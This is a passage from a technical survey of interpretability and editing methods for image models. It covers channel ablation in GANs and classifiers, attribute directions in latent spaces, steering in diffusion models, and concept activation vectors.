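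The effect of switching channels on at a single position depended on the position. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door channels at a position on a building in a church scene, a door appeared whose size, angle and style suited the building. Doors appeared especially readily where there was a window or brickwork, and sometimes the edit only enlarged an existing door. The same values produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Researchers later edited the channels of a maze-playing agent in a similar way.

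Bau and colleagues followed the edit through the later layers to see where the effect was lost. The relative change in activations increased up to the twelfth layer, and by the fourteenth it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about the surroundings. This locates the suppression only roughly, and *GAN Dissection* does not explain how it works.

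### Silencing the channels behind visual faults

Some channels were most active in images with obvious visual faults. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 channels and picked out 20 faulty channels in about ten minutes. They switched off these 20 and, as a control, 20 random channels. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of an image classifier's representations of generated and real images (lower is better). They also asked people whether the edited or the original image looked more realistic.

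| Channels switched off | Fréchet Inception Distance | Edited image preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
| 20 random channels | 43.17 | 49.9% |
| 20 faulty channels | 27.14 | 72.4% |

The control shows that the improvement depends on which 20 channels are removed. But Bau and colleagues measured the distance on 10,000 images that strongly activated the faulty channels, so the improvement for an average image is probably smaller.

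They also tried to find the faulty channels automatically by computing the distance separately for each channel, using the images that most activated it. Half of the 20 worst channels on this measure were among the 20 they had picked by eye. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) proposed a method that detects and corrects faults using the generator's own activations, without human labels or a second network.

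### Selectivity and importance in classifiers

In the generators, channels that matched an object often helped to draw it. A result from image classifiers published earlier in 2018 seemed to point the other way. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

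$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. In convolutional networks, they treated each channel as one unit.

Morcos and colleagues then clamped units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for a class hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and the later layers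 showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result extends to features such as wheels or snow.

In a second set of experiments, Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly random labels, which a network can only memorise. They switched off more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell sooner in the memorising networks. Adding random noise to all units, which disturbs directions that don't line up with single units, also harmed these networks more.

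The same pattern appeared without random labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. This makes robustness a useful sign of good generalisation, but it doesn't show that increasing robustness would improve generalisation.

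Morcos and colleagues clamped units to zero, contrary to the usual advice to ablate to the mean, because clamping them to their mean did more damage. Units in their networks output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so zero is an ordinary value for them. A channel held at its mean is slightly active on every image, including those where it would normally output zero.

### Damage to particular classes

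Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-channel removals but recorded the accuracy for each class as well as the average. They used classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and on Places, which has 365 scene classes. In one Places network, removing a channel that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

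The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will look large even if an edit has only random effects, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing a channel with removing a random direction. For the random direction, they rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one of the rotated directions and undid the rotation. Removing a channel did more damage to its worst-hit class. They also removed several channels one after another, each time choosing the one that most harmed a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made a negligible difference.

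The two papers' measurements are compatible because an average over many classes hides a large loss in one class. Suppose removing channel A lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points, while removing channel B lowers accuracy on each of the 365 classes by one point. Overall accuracy falls by $50/365 \approx 0.14$ points for A and by one point for B. By that measure B is seven times as important, even though A is the selective channel and one class depends heavily on it. Zhou and colleagues found that selectivity predicts the damage to the worst-hit class, and they confirmed that it is a poor guide to overall damage. They did not test the claim about memorising networks.

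The papers disagree over whether selective units are worth studying. The evidence favours Zhou and colleagues' view that they are, at least for understanding how a trained network recognises bedrooms. Removing selective units from a trained network cannot show whether a network needs them to perform well, which is a separate question.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training by adding a term that penalises selectivity. In a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, this lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could reduce selectivity about twentyfold while losing about two percentage points of accuracy. When they rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy fell in every network. They also checked that the penalised networks had not moved the selectivity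 from single channels to combinations of channels. A classifier can thus learn to work well without very selective channels, even though a normally trained one relies on those it has.

### Twenty channels for each scene

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues applied the matching procedure to VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 365 scenes of Places, and combined it with removing channels for each scene. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 channels. For each scene, they ranked these channels by how much removing each one hurt performance on training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on other images, to avoid choosing channels that matter only for the test images. They scored each scene as a yes-or-no question, giving equal total weight to images of the scene and images of everything else, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

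| Channels removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing the 20 channels most important to a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

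The table shows both sides of the earlier dispute in one network. Overall accuracy barely changes, while accuracy on one class falls almost to chance. The results also suggest why class selectivity is an awkward measure. Channels important to many scenes matched objects better than those important to one scene or none. A channel that responds to snow helps to recognise several kinds of scene, so its class selectivity can be moderate even though it responds to one easily named thing.

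With only the 20 channels left on and the other 492 switched off, the network could still usually distinguish a ski resort from other scenes, but it could no longer identify most of the other scenes.

### Redundancy and compensation

If two channels carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such cases by removing pairs of units from a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined. After losing one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, though it had classified them all correctly after losing either unit alone. Similarly, testing units one at a time had failed to reveal the short-range number units of an LSTM.

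Units that carry different information can also produce this pattern, which Meyes and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Suppose the score for "six" is 3 points above the next digit's, and two units each contribute 2 points to that lead, one by responding to the loop at the bottom and the other to the curve at the top. Removing either unit leaves "six" ahead by 1 point, and removing both puts it 1 point behind. The network makes no error until both units are gone, even though neither is a copy of the other. Measuring the lead instead of counting errors would show the effect of each removal.

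*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimates each channel's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a channel to different sets of other channels. If either of two identical channels is enough for the task, each gets half the credit, whereas removing them one at a time would give neither any credit. Removing the 30 channels with the highest values effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, so a small group can matter to the whole task even where removing single channels barely affects average accuracy.

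Other units can also compensate for a missing one. In a network without recurrent connections, silencing a channel cannot change the other channels in its layer, because they receive their input from the layer below. Only later layers can change, as they may have done when walls appeared behind the missing trees. Later layers can also learn to compensate through retraining. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the channels in one layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, and retrained the layers after it. One pass through the training images brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of its original value. The remaining channels therefore held enough information for the later layers to recover nearly all the accuracy, but the intact network may not have used it that way.

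Removing a unit can improve accuracy on some classes. Removing one unit from the digit classifier lowered its overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised its accuracy on fives by 5.7 points. A classifier chooses one answer, so reducing the evidence for one digit can correct errors on another. Average accuracy may therefore stay the same when gains on some classes offset losses on others.

A clear drop in one class, beyond what random removals cause, is good evidence that the network uses the unit, but the lack of a drop is weak evidence that it doesn't. Switching units on partly avoids this problem, because a channel that can draw a door may do so whether or not other channels can too. The average causal effect in *GAN Dissection* adds the results of switching channels on and off, so a set of channels can score highly if switching it on adds many doors, even if switching it off erases few.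 Switching units on can also produce false negatives, since the channels that draw a door on a brick wall have no visible effect in the sky.

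## Moving image representations along attribute directions

Switching on a set of channels can add a door to a picture, but a smile or a change of age affects many parts of a face at once. To change such attributes, researchers usually moved a whole vector along one direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The methods differ in how they find $v$ and in what $h$ is. In many image generators, $h$ is the latent code, so the edit changes the generator's input instead of a hidden layer.

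### Arithmetic on a generator's input

Besides removing window channels from DCGAN, Radford and colleagues did arithmetic on its latent codes. They trained a version of the network on about 350,000 images of faces, generated new faces and chose three examples each of smiling women, neutral women and neutral men. They then combined the mean codes of the three groups:

$$\bar{z}_{\text{smiling woman}} - \bar{z}_{\text{neutral woman}} + \bar{z}_{\text{neutral man}}$$

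The generator drew a smiling man from the resulting code. The same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of faces. Radford and colleagues also computed a "turn" vector from the averaged codes of faces looking left and right. Adding it to random codes reliably turned the heads. They showed example images but reported no success rates. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile arithmetic in a Progressive GAN, also with examples only.

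The arithmetic was unstable with one example per group instead of three. A rough calculation suggests this was partly because the combined codes were too long. If the entries of the codes are independent and have variance 1, combining three single codes gives entries with variance 3. The result is about 1.7 times as long as a typical code, and the generator hardly ever received codes that long in training. Averaging three codes in each group first reduces the variance to 1/3, so combining three of these averages brings it back to 1.

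*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) described a similar problem with blending two codes along a straight line. A code with 100 normally distributed entries nearly always has a length close to 10, but the midpoint between two such codes has a length of only about 7. White moved along an arc instead, which keeps the length nearly constant and gave sharper images.

### Removing a second attribute from a difference vector

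White also computed a smile vector from CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs, by subtracting the mean code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Here too, $h$ is the latent code. Subtracting the vector removed smiles, but it also made faces look more male. The labels explain why. Out of every 100 photographs, the groups are:

| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
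| Smiling | 17 | 31 | 48 |
| Not smiling | 25 | 27 | 52 |

Only 35 per cent of the smiling faces are male, compared with 48 per cent of the others. (White's text says that 42 per cent of the men and 58 per cent of the women smile, but the table gives 40 and 53 per cent.) Suppose that smiling adds a vector $s$ to the code, that being male adds $m$, and that the groups do not otherwise differ on average. The difference of means is then

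$$s + \left(\frac{17}{48} - \frac{25}{52}\right) m \approx s - 0.13\,m$$

Subtracting this vector to remove a smile also adds $0.13\,m$. White corrected the bias by duplicating photographs until the four groups (smiling and non-smiling men and women) were the same size. Half of the faces in each mean are then male, so $m$ cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

Smiling and having an open mouth overlap much more. Of the 48 smiling faces, 36 have an open mouth, compared with 12 of the other 52. By the same calculation, the uncorrected smile vector contains about half of the open-mouth vector ($0.75 - 0.23 = 0.52$). After balancing, White could change the smile and the mouth separately.

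Balancing works only for labelled attributes. White tried to sharpen images by subtracting a vector based on CelebA's "blurry" label, but this also brightened them, probably because the labellers tended to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White blurred a large set of training images with a filter and subtracted the mean code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Each photograph appears in both sets, so differences between photographs cancel. Subtracting the new vector sharpened images without brightening them.

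### Adding a difference vector to a classifier's features

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, used no generator at all. Their $h$ is a set of hidden layers in the image classifier VGG-19. To add a moustache to a photograph $x$, for example, the method takes four steps:

1. Find the 100 most similar faces with a moustache and the 100 most similar faces without one, by counting matching labels or by comparing activations.
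2. Run VGG-19 on both sets, record the activations $\phi$ at three convolutional layers and subtract the means, which gives $w = \bar\phi_{\text{with}} - \bar\phi_{\text{without}}$.
3. Add the vector to the activations for the photograph itself, which gives the target $\phi(x) + \alpha w$.
4. Search by gradient descent for an image $z$ whose activations come close to this target.

The last step minimises

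$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(x) + \alpha w - \phi(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

where $R$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels, the three layers hold about a million activations, while the image has only 120,000 colour values. In general, no image produces the target exactly, and the search settles for a near match.

Restricting the means to similar faces serves the same purpose as White's balancing.

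Upchurch and colleagues compared their method, Deep Feature Interpolation, with AEGAN, an autoencoder trained with a discriminator, which also edits faces by adding vectors to a code. They applied six changes to 38 photographs of men and asked 136 people which result showed the attribute better while preserving the man's identity. The participants preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall. The ratio was lowest for ageing (4.6 to 1) and highest for adding glasses (38 to 1).

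From this, Upchurch and colleagues concluded that a classifier's representation is as good for editing as an autoencoder's. But the comparison does not isolate the representations, because AEGAN has to redraw the whole face from a compact code and loses some of the person's identity, while the classifier's million activations preserve nearly everything about the original photograph. Their complete method works better on this task, but this does not show that its directions are better.

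The method was less successful at filling in the missing half of an image, where a purpose-built generator called disCVAE did better. It also cannot rotate objects or change their shape, because it needs the same parts at the same positions in all the images. When the comparison sets were too large, they mixed faces looking left with faces looking right. The mean of two such groups need not correspond to any face, and the edited nose had two tips.

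Deep Feature Interpolation is the closest of these early image methods to steering transformers with a difference of means. It computes the vector from the hidden layers of VGG-19, an existing network not trained for editing, and adds it to the same layers. But it computes a new vector for each photograph and does not run the layers above the edit. The experiment therefore shows that the difference vector corresponds to a visible change, but not that VGG-19 uses this direction to classify images.

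### Taking the direction from a classifier's boundary

White had also used attribute vectors as classifiers. Taking the dot product of the smile vector with a face's code recognised smiles with 87 per cent accuracy in one network and 68 per cent in another. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) did the reverse, taking an attribute's direction from a trained classifier. Other researchers obtained concept activation vectors in the same way and used them to test image classifiers.

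Shen and colleagues' method, InterFaceGAN, edits the 512-number latent code of a Progressive GAN, so $h$ is again the generator's input. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score them for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear support vector machine on 70 per cent of these faces' codes. This classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary, leaving as wide a margin as it can. The direction $v$ is the boundary's normal $n$, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary.

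The classifiers were right on 95.6 to 100 per cent of the remaining extreme faces. On the other generated faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose, so the boundaries separate clear cases much better than ordinary faces. Moving codes across the boundaries changed the intended attribute, although Shen and colleagues again showed this with pictures instead of success rates. They also trained a classifier on 4,000 faces with visible faults and reduced such faults by moving codes along the normal to its boundary. Bau and colleagues had similarly reduced faults by silencing channels.

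Making a face older also tended to make it male. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtracted the part of the age direction that lies along the gender direction:

$$n' = n_{\text{age}} - (n_{\text{age}} \cdot n_{\text{gender}})\,n_{\text{gender}}$$

The dot product of the two directions is 0.49. Moving a code by 3 units along the original age direction therefore also moves it by 1.47 towards male. Moving it along $n'$ leaves the gender value unchanged, but each unit of $n'$ raises the age value by only $1 - 0.49^2 = 0.76$, so the same change in age takes about 3.9 units. Shen and colleagues used the same correction to add glasses while keeping age and gender fixed.

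The correction depends on how accurate the classifiers' directions are. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) gives an example in which most faces with glasses are old and male, and most without are young and female. This tilts the glasses direction towards age and gender. The paper proposes balancing the samples before training the classifier, as White had done before subtracting means.

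The projection also failed in StyleGAN, a generator that converts the latent code $z$ into another vector $w$ and draws the image from that. Since $w$ is a hidden layer, it can serve as $h$. Long moves in $w$ worked better than long moves in $z$. But Shen and colleagues found an age direction in this space that also added glasses, although it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction. The projection had no effect because there was almost nothing to subtract. If a face's glasses depended only on its position along the glasses direction, a move at right angles to that direction could not add them.

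### Learning directions for zoom and shift

Camera movements need no labels, because a program can apply them to any picture. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used this to learn directions in the latent code of BigGAN, a generator for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They generated an image $G(z)$, zoomed or shifted it with ordinary image processing and looked for one vector $w$ that would make the generator produce the same change:

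$$w^* = \arg\min_w \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(G(z + \alpha w),\ \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\right)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the two images pixel by pixel. When a shift leaves an empty strip at the edge, the loss excludes that strip, and the generator has to fill it in. For zoom, the step along $w$ is proportional to the logarithm of the magnification, because adding steps in the code has to multiply the magnification in the image. Two twofold enlargements, for example, make the image four times as large.

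The learned vectors worked only over a limited range. Shifting moved the most common position of the main object's centre from the middle of the image to between 0.3 and 0.7 of its width or height. Image quality dropped sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and declined once the zoom passed a factor of eight. Zooming in on a Persian cat stopped enlarging it at some point, however large the step.

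The limits differed between classes. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, presumably because almost all fire engines in the training photographs are red. Jahanian and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 classes by comparing the spread of each property in the training photographs with how much they could change it. The correlations were 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical shifts and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. All were statistically significant, but they account for only 8 to 35 per cent of the variance.

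Jahanian and colleagues tested this more directly by training a small generator of handwritten digits with and without shifted, zoomed and otherwise edited copies of the training images. With the copies, moving along the learned directions came closer to producing the intended changes. Training the generator and the direction together improved the match further. On CIFAR-10 photographs, none of these approaches produced realistic changes, and joint training did worst. Moving StyleGAN's hidden vector $w$ produced green faces, although its training photographs contained none.

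Jahanian and colleagues also tried curved paths, using a small network to choose each step from the current code. The curved paths came closer to the intended zoom, but the images looked less realistic. They describe straight paths as equally effective and suggest that the generator arranges these changes roughly linearly. They also consider a network that chooses the direction from $z$ but must work for every step size, and prove that the direction stays constant along each path. Every path must then be straight, but different images could still have different directions, so the proof doesn't support their claim that the network ends up ignoring $z$.

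### Edits at the bottleneck of diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. In the earlier models, a U-Net predicts the noise at each step. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a small grid with many channels, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited the activations at the bottleneck, which they call h-space. The layer $h$ is a hidden layer, and the rest of the network computes its output from the edited activations at multiple denoising steps.

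At each step, the sampler uses the predicted noise twice. It first estimates the finished image, $P_t$, and then adds back a smaller amount of noise, $D_t$. In the notation of *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), the edited step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t(\text{edited } h_t) + D_t(\text{original } h_t)$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 0 for pure noise and 1 for a finished image. Kwon and colleagues used the edited activations only for $P_t$, because the two effects would otherwise nearly cancel. Suppose $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, and the edit raises the predicted noise for a pixel by 1. The change in $P_t$ lowers the pixel's next value by 0.72, while the change in $D_t$ would raise it by 0.69. Editing both would leave a change of only 0.03.

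This requires running the U-Net twice at each step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that editing both terms with a longer vector gives very similar images. This fits the calculation, in which editing both terms weakens the change but does not reverse it.

Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift has a similar effect on different images, that longer shifts have stronger effects, and that shifts remain consistent across time steps. They applied the method to three model designs, with images of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and portraits. According to *ColorwAI* (2024), Kwon and colleagues had to train an additional network to find the shifts, while the later method Boundary Diffusion used the normal to a support vector machine's hyperplane, as InterFaceGAN had done.

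The bottleneck does not control the whole image. Some information in a U-Net bypasses it through connections that carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half (*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, 2025). This can help preserve the rest of the picture, but it also limits what an edit can change.

Later work on U-Nets changed how researchers find the vector and when they add it. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives directions from the network's weights without generating any images. *CASL* (2026) computes a shift for the bottleneck using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned set. It applies the shift only during the noisier half of the steps. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) learns one direction per class from labelled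 examples and reuses it in every generation, whereas most earlier methods tailored the edit to a particular image.

### Transformers that generate images

Newer diffusion models replace the U-Net with a transformer, which represents the image and the prompt as lists of vectors, called tokens, and has no bottleneck. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, therefore had to choose another place to edit in the transformer Flux. Each block takes a state $X$, computes an update $R$ and outputs $X + R$. Let a plus sign mark the values for a prompt with some concept, and a minus sign those for the same prompt without it. Adding the difference between the updates gives

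$$X^- + R^- + (R^+ - R^-) = X^- + R^+$$

which still lacks the difference $X^+ - X^-$. Adding the difference between the blocks' outputs gives exactly $X^+ + R^+$. This is exact for one pair of prompts, but only approximate when the vector is a mean over many pairs and the prompt is new.

Konovalova and colleagues computed such means from 20 pairs of prompts for an object and 135 pairs for nudity. They subtracted the vectors from the prompt's tokens in selected blocks, so $h$ is a hidden layer. They also edited a vector that summarizes the prompt and is an input to the transformer. On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, these edits reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 612 to 105. With the best method based on retraining, the detector found more than three times as many as with these edits. Using the vector from the first step at all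 later steps worked as well as computing a separate vector for each step, and vectors from a faster version of Flux also worked in the slower one.

This line of work draws on activation steering in language models as well as on earlier image edits. *D-Scope* (2026) takes one fixed direction from a sparse autoencoder and adds it to a transformer's hidden states at every step. *ELROND* (2026) instead edits the input, adding a direction to the vector for one word of the prompt before that vector reaches the image network.

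### What smooth edits show about linear structure

A face that gradually ages as $\alpha$ grows looks like evidence that age varies along a straight line. But generators are continuous functions, and a small enough step in any direction, even a random one, changes the image gradually. If $f$ measures an attribute of the output, then for small $\alpha$

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, \nabla f(h) \cdot v$$

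This holds for any smooth function. Linear structure also requires that the same step have roughly the same effect from different starting points and over distances comparable to the usual spread of $h$.

Adding a direction vector can appear to work in a casual test even when the attribute is stored on a curve. Suppose two units encode a head's angle as a point on a circle, from $(1, 0)$ for 0 degrees to $(0, 1)$ for 90 degrees, and the generator uses only the angle of that point. The table shows the result of adding $\alpha v$ with $v = (0, 1)$.

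| $\alpha$ | Angle, starting from 0° | Angle, starting from 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 70° |
| 1 | 45° | 75° |
| 2 | 63° | 80° |
| 10 | 84° | 87° |

The head turns smoothly in the intended direction and stops just short of 90 degrees, much as the Persian cat stopped growing. The same step of 0.5 turns one head by 27 degrees and the other, which starts from a different position, by 10. Only this comparison reveals the curve, and a few pictures without it would suggest a working "turn" direction. A plateau may therefore come from a curved code, from a lack of suitable training images or from both.

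InterFaceGAN provides better evidence than smoothness. If each attribute depends linearly on a code with independent, equally variable entries, the correlation between two attributes across generated faces must equal the dot product of their directions. Shen and colleagues measured both:

| Attributes | Dot product of directions | Correlation across faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
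| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The close match is evidence that these attributes are arranged roughly linearly in the latent code. This evidence does not extend to StyleGAN's $w$, where moving along the age direction added glasses.

Edits can fail at large $\alpha$ even if ordinary codes have linear structure. In InterFaceGAN, faces no longer resembled the original person once their codes were more than about 5 units from the boundary. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the generator had almost no training there. Checking the code's length would not detect the problem, because adding 5 units at right angles to a typical code increases its length only from 22.6 to 23.2.

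Large edits can also damage images that they should leave alone. *MidSteer* (2026) tested CASteer, a method that adds difference vectors where the prompt enters the image network, by using it to replace violence with peace. Raising the strength from 1 to 5 lowered the images' match with "violence" from 60.5 to 51.4. For prompts about nature, the match with the prompt hardly changed (62.7 and 62.3), but the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 25.9 to 70.5. Prompts that already asked for peace produced less peaceful images, with the match falling from 63.5 without steering to 52.1 at the highest strength.

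## Testing, removing and correcting concepts in image classifiers

Deep Feature Interpolation added difference vectors to the hidden layers of an image classifier, but it did not test whether the classifier uses those directions to recognise anything. A classifier outputs class scores, so one can test this directly by moving the activations along a direction and measuring how the scores change. Some researchers used such directions to measure what a classifier relies on, and others used them to remove unwanted cues. A third approach trains the network with one hidden unit for each named concept, so there is no need to search for directions.

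### How a class score responds to a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested, for example, whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes. They collected images of striped objects and random images, recorded the activations $h$ at one layer for both sets, and trained a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector $v$. It is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, like the directions that InterFaceGAN later used to edit faces.

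Let $G_k(h)$ be the score for class $k$ that the upper layers compute from $h$. The sensitivity of this score to the concept, for an image $x$, is the derivative along $v$:

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{G_k(h + \epsilon v) - G_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla G_k(h) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the images $X_k$ of that class for which the derivative is positive:

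$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\lvert\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}\rvert}{\lvert X_k \rvert}$$

If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect scores as highly as one with a large effect.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its mean score differs from 0.5. This removes directions whose effect varies from run to run, but a concept with a weak effect can still pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 over 500 runs, a mean of 0.53 is more than three standard errors from 0.5.

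In the image classifier GoogLeNet, stripes mattered for zebras and the colour red for fire engines. Dots also had a high score for zebras at one layer, but that result failed the t-test. At every layer where the vectors passed the test, stripes were the most important of the textures compared. The method also revealed unintended associations, such as a strong influence of the concept "female" on the class "apron".

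Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores against an independent measure of what the networks used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks had relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy and the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. When fifty people were shown heat maps of the important pixels instead of TCAV scores, they identified the more important concept, picture or caption, only 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

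A network that graded eye damage from diabetes often mistook level 1 for level 2. TCAV showed that the network's score for level 1 responded to a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The doctor who reviewed the result wanted to tell the network to give this sign less weight, but TCAV computes a slope without changing the activations or weights. The slope also describes only the effect of a very small edit to the activations, and a score that rises at first may fall when the edit is larger.

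### Projecting out a spurious cue

Clever Hans was a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his examiner's body language. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) looked for image classifiers that similarly get the right answer from irrelevant cues. They clustered maps of the pixels that mattered for each prediction and found several such cues in ImageNet, including watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

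Their method, Class Artifact Compensation, trains a linear classifier to separate activations with and without the cue and takes its normal $v$, again of length 1. One version then inserts a projection into the network:

$$h' = (I - vv^\top)h + vv^\top z$$

Here $z$ is the mean activation for clean images, those without the cue. The formula sets the component of every image's activation along $v$ to $v \cdot z$ and leaves the components perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Take $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $v \cdot h = 2.6$, and suppose $v \cdot z = 0.5$. The projection subtracts $2.1v$ and gives $(1.74, -0.68)$. Using the clean average instead of zero keeps the activation close to its usual values, as does replacing a single unit's activation with its mean. The edit is harmless to clean images only if their activations vary little along $v$ and the network encodes nothing else in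 that direction.

The other version adds the cue during fine-tuning. If mannequin heads appear with every class, they no longer help to recognise stoles, and the network must learn to use other features. Anders and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, colouring 20 per cent of the training images of one digit. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate on similarly coloured test sets, but accuracy fell to as little as 10 per cent when every test image had the colour. After further training with 20 per cent of every digit coloured, all the networks did nearly as well on fully coloured images as on the ordinary test set, where accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent.

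With photographs, they added the cue to a hidden layer's activations and retrained only the layers above it. This did not reduce accuracy on unmodified images from 100 ImageNet classes, and the retrained network did far better than an ordinarily fine-tuned one when the cue was present. But they also used $v$ to add the cue to the test images' activations, so the result shows only that the network had learned to ignore $v$.

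This problem is worse for the projection, which removes anything added along $v$, whatever $v$ represents. The results on photographs of skin lesions illustrate it. Coloured plasters appeared only beside moles of one harmless type, called nevi. Anders and colleagues added the plaster vector to the activations, with and without the projection, and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the training images:

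| | Input layer: true class | Input layer: nevus | Layer 4: true class | Layer 4: nevus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Plaster vector added | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Vector added, then projection | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Adding the vector at layer 4 made the network predict nevi, as expected if the vector represents plasters. Adding the input-layer vector had the opposite effect, so that vector cannot represent the plaster cue, yet the projection still undid most of the damage. Anders and colleagues recognise that recovery alone proves little, and they also used heat maps to check that the vector responded to plasters.

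Their experiment with coloured digits avoids the circularity because they coloured the test images themselves. The projection improved accuracy on these images, while projecting out a random vector severely reduced it.

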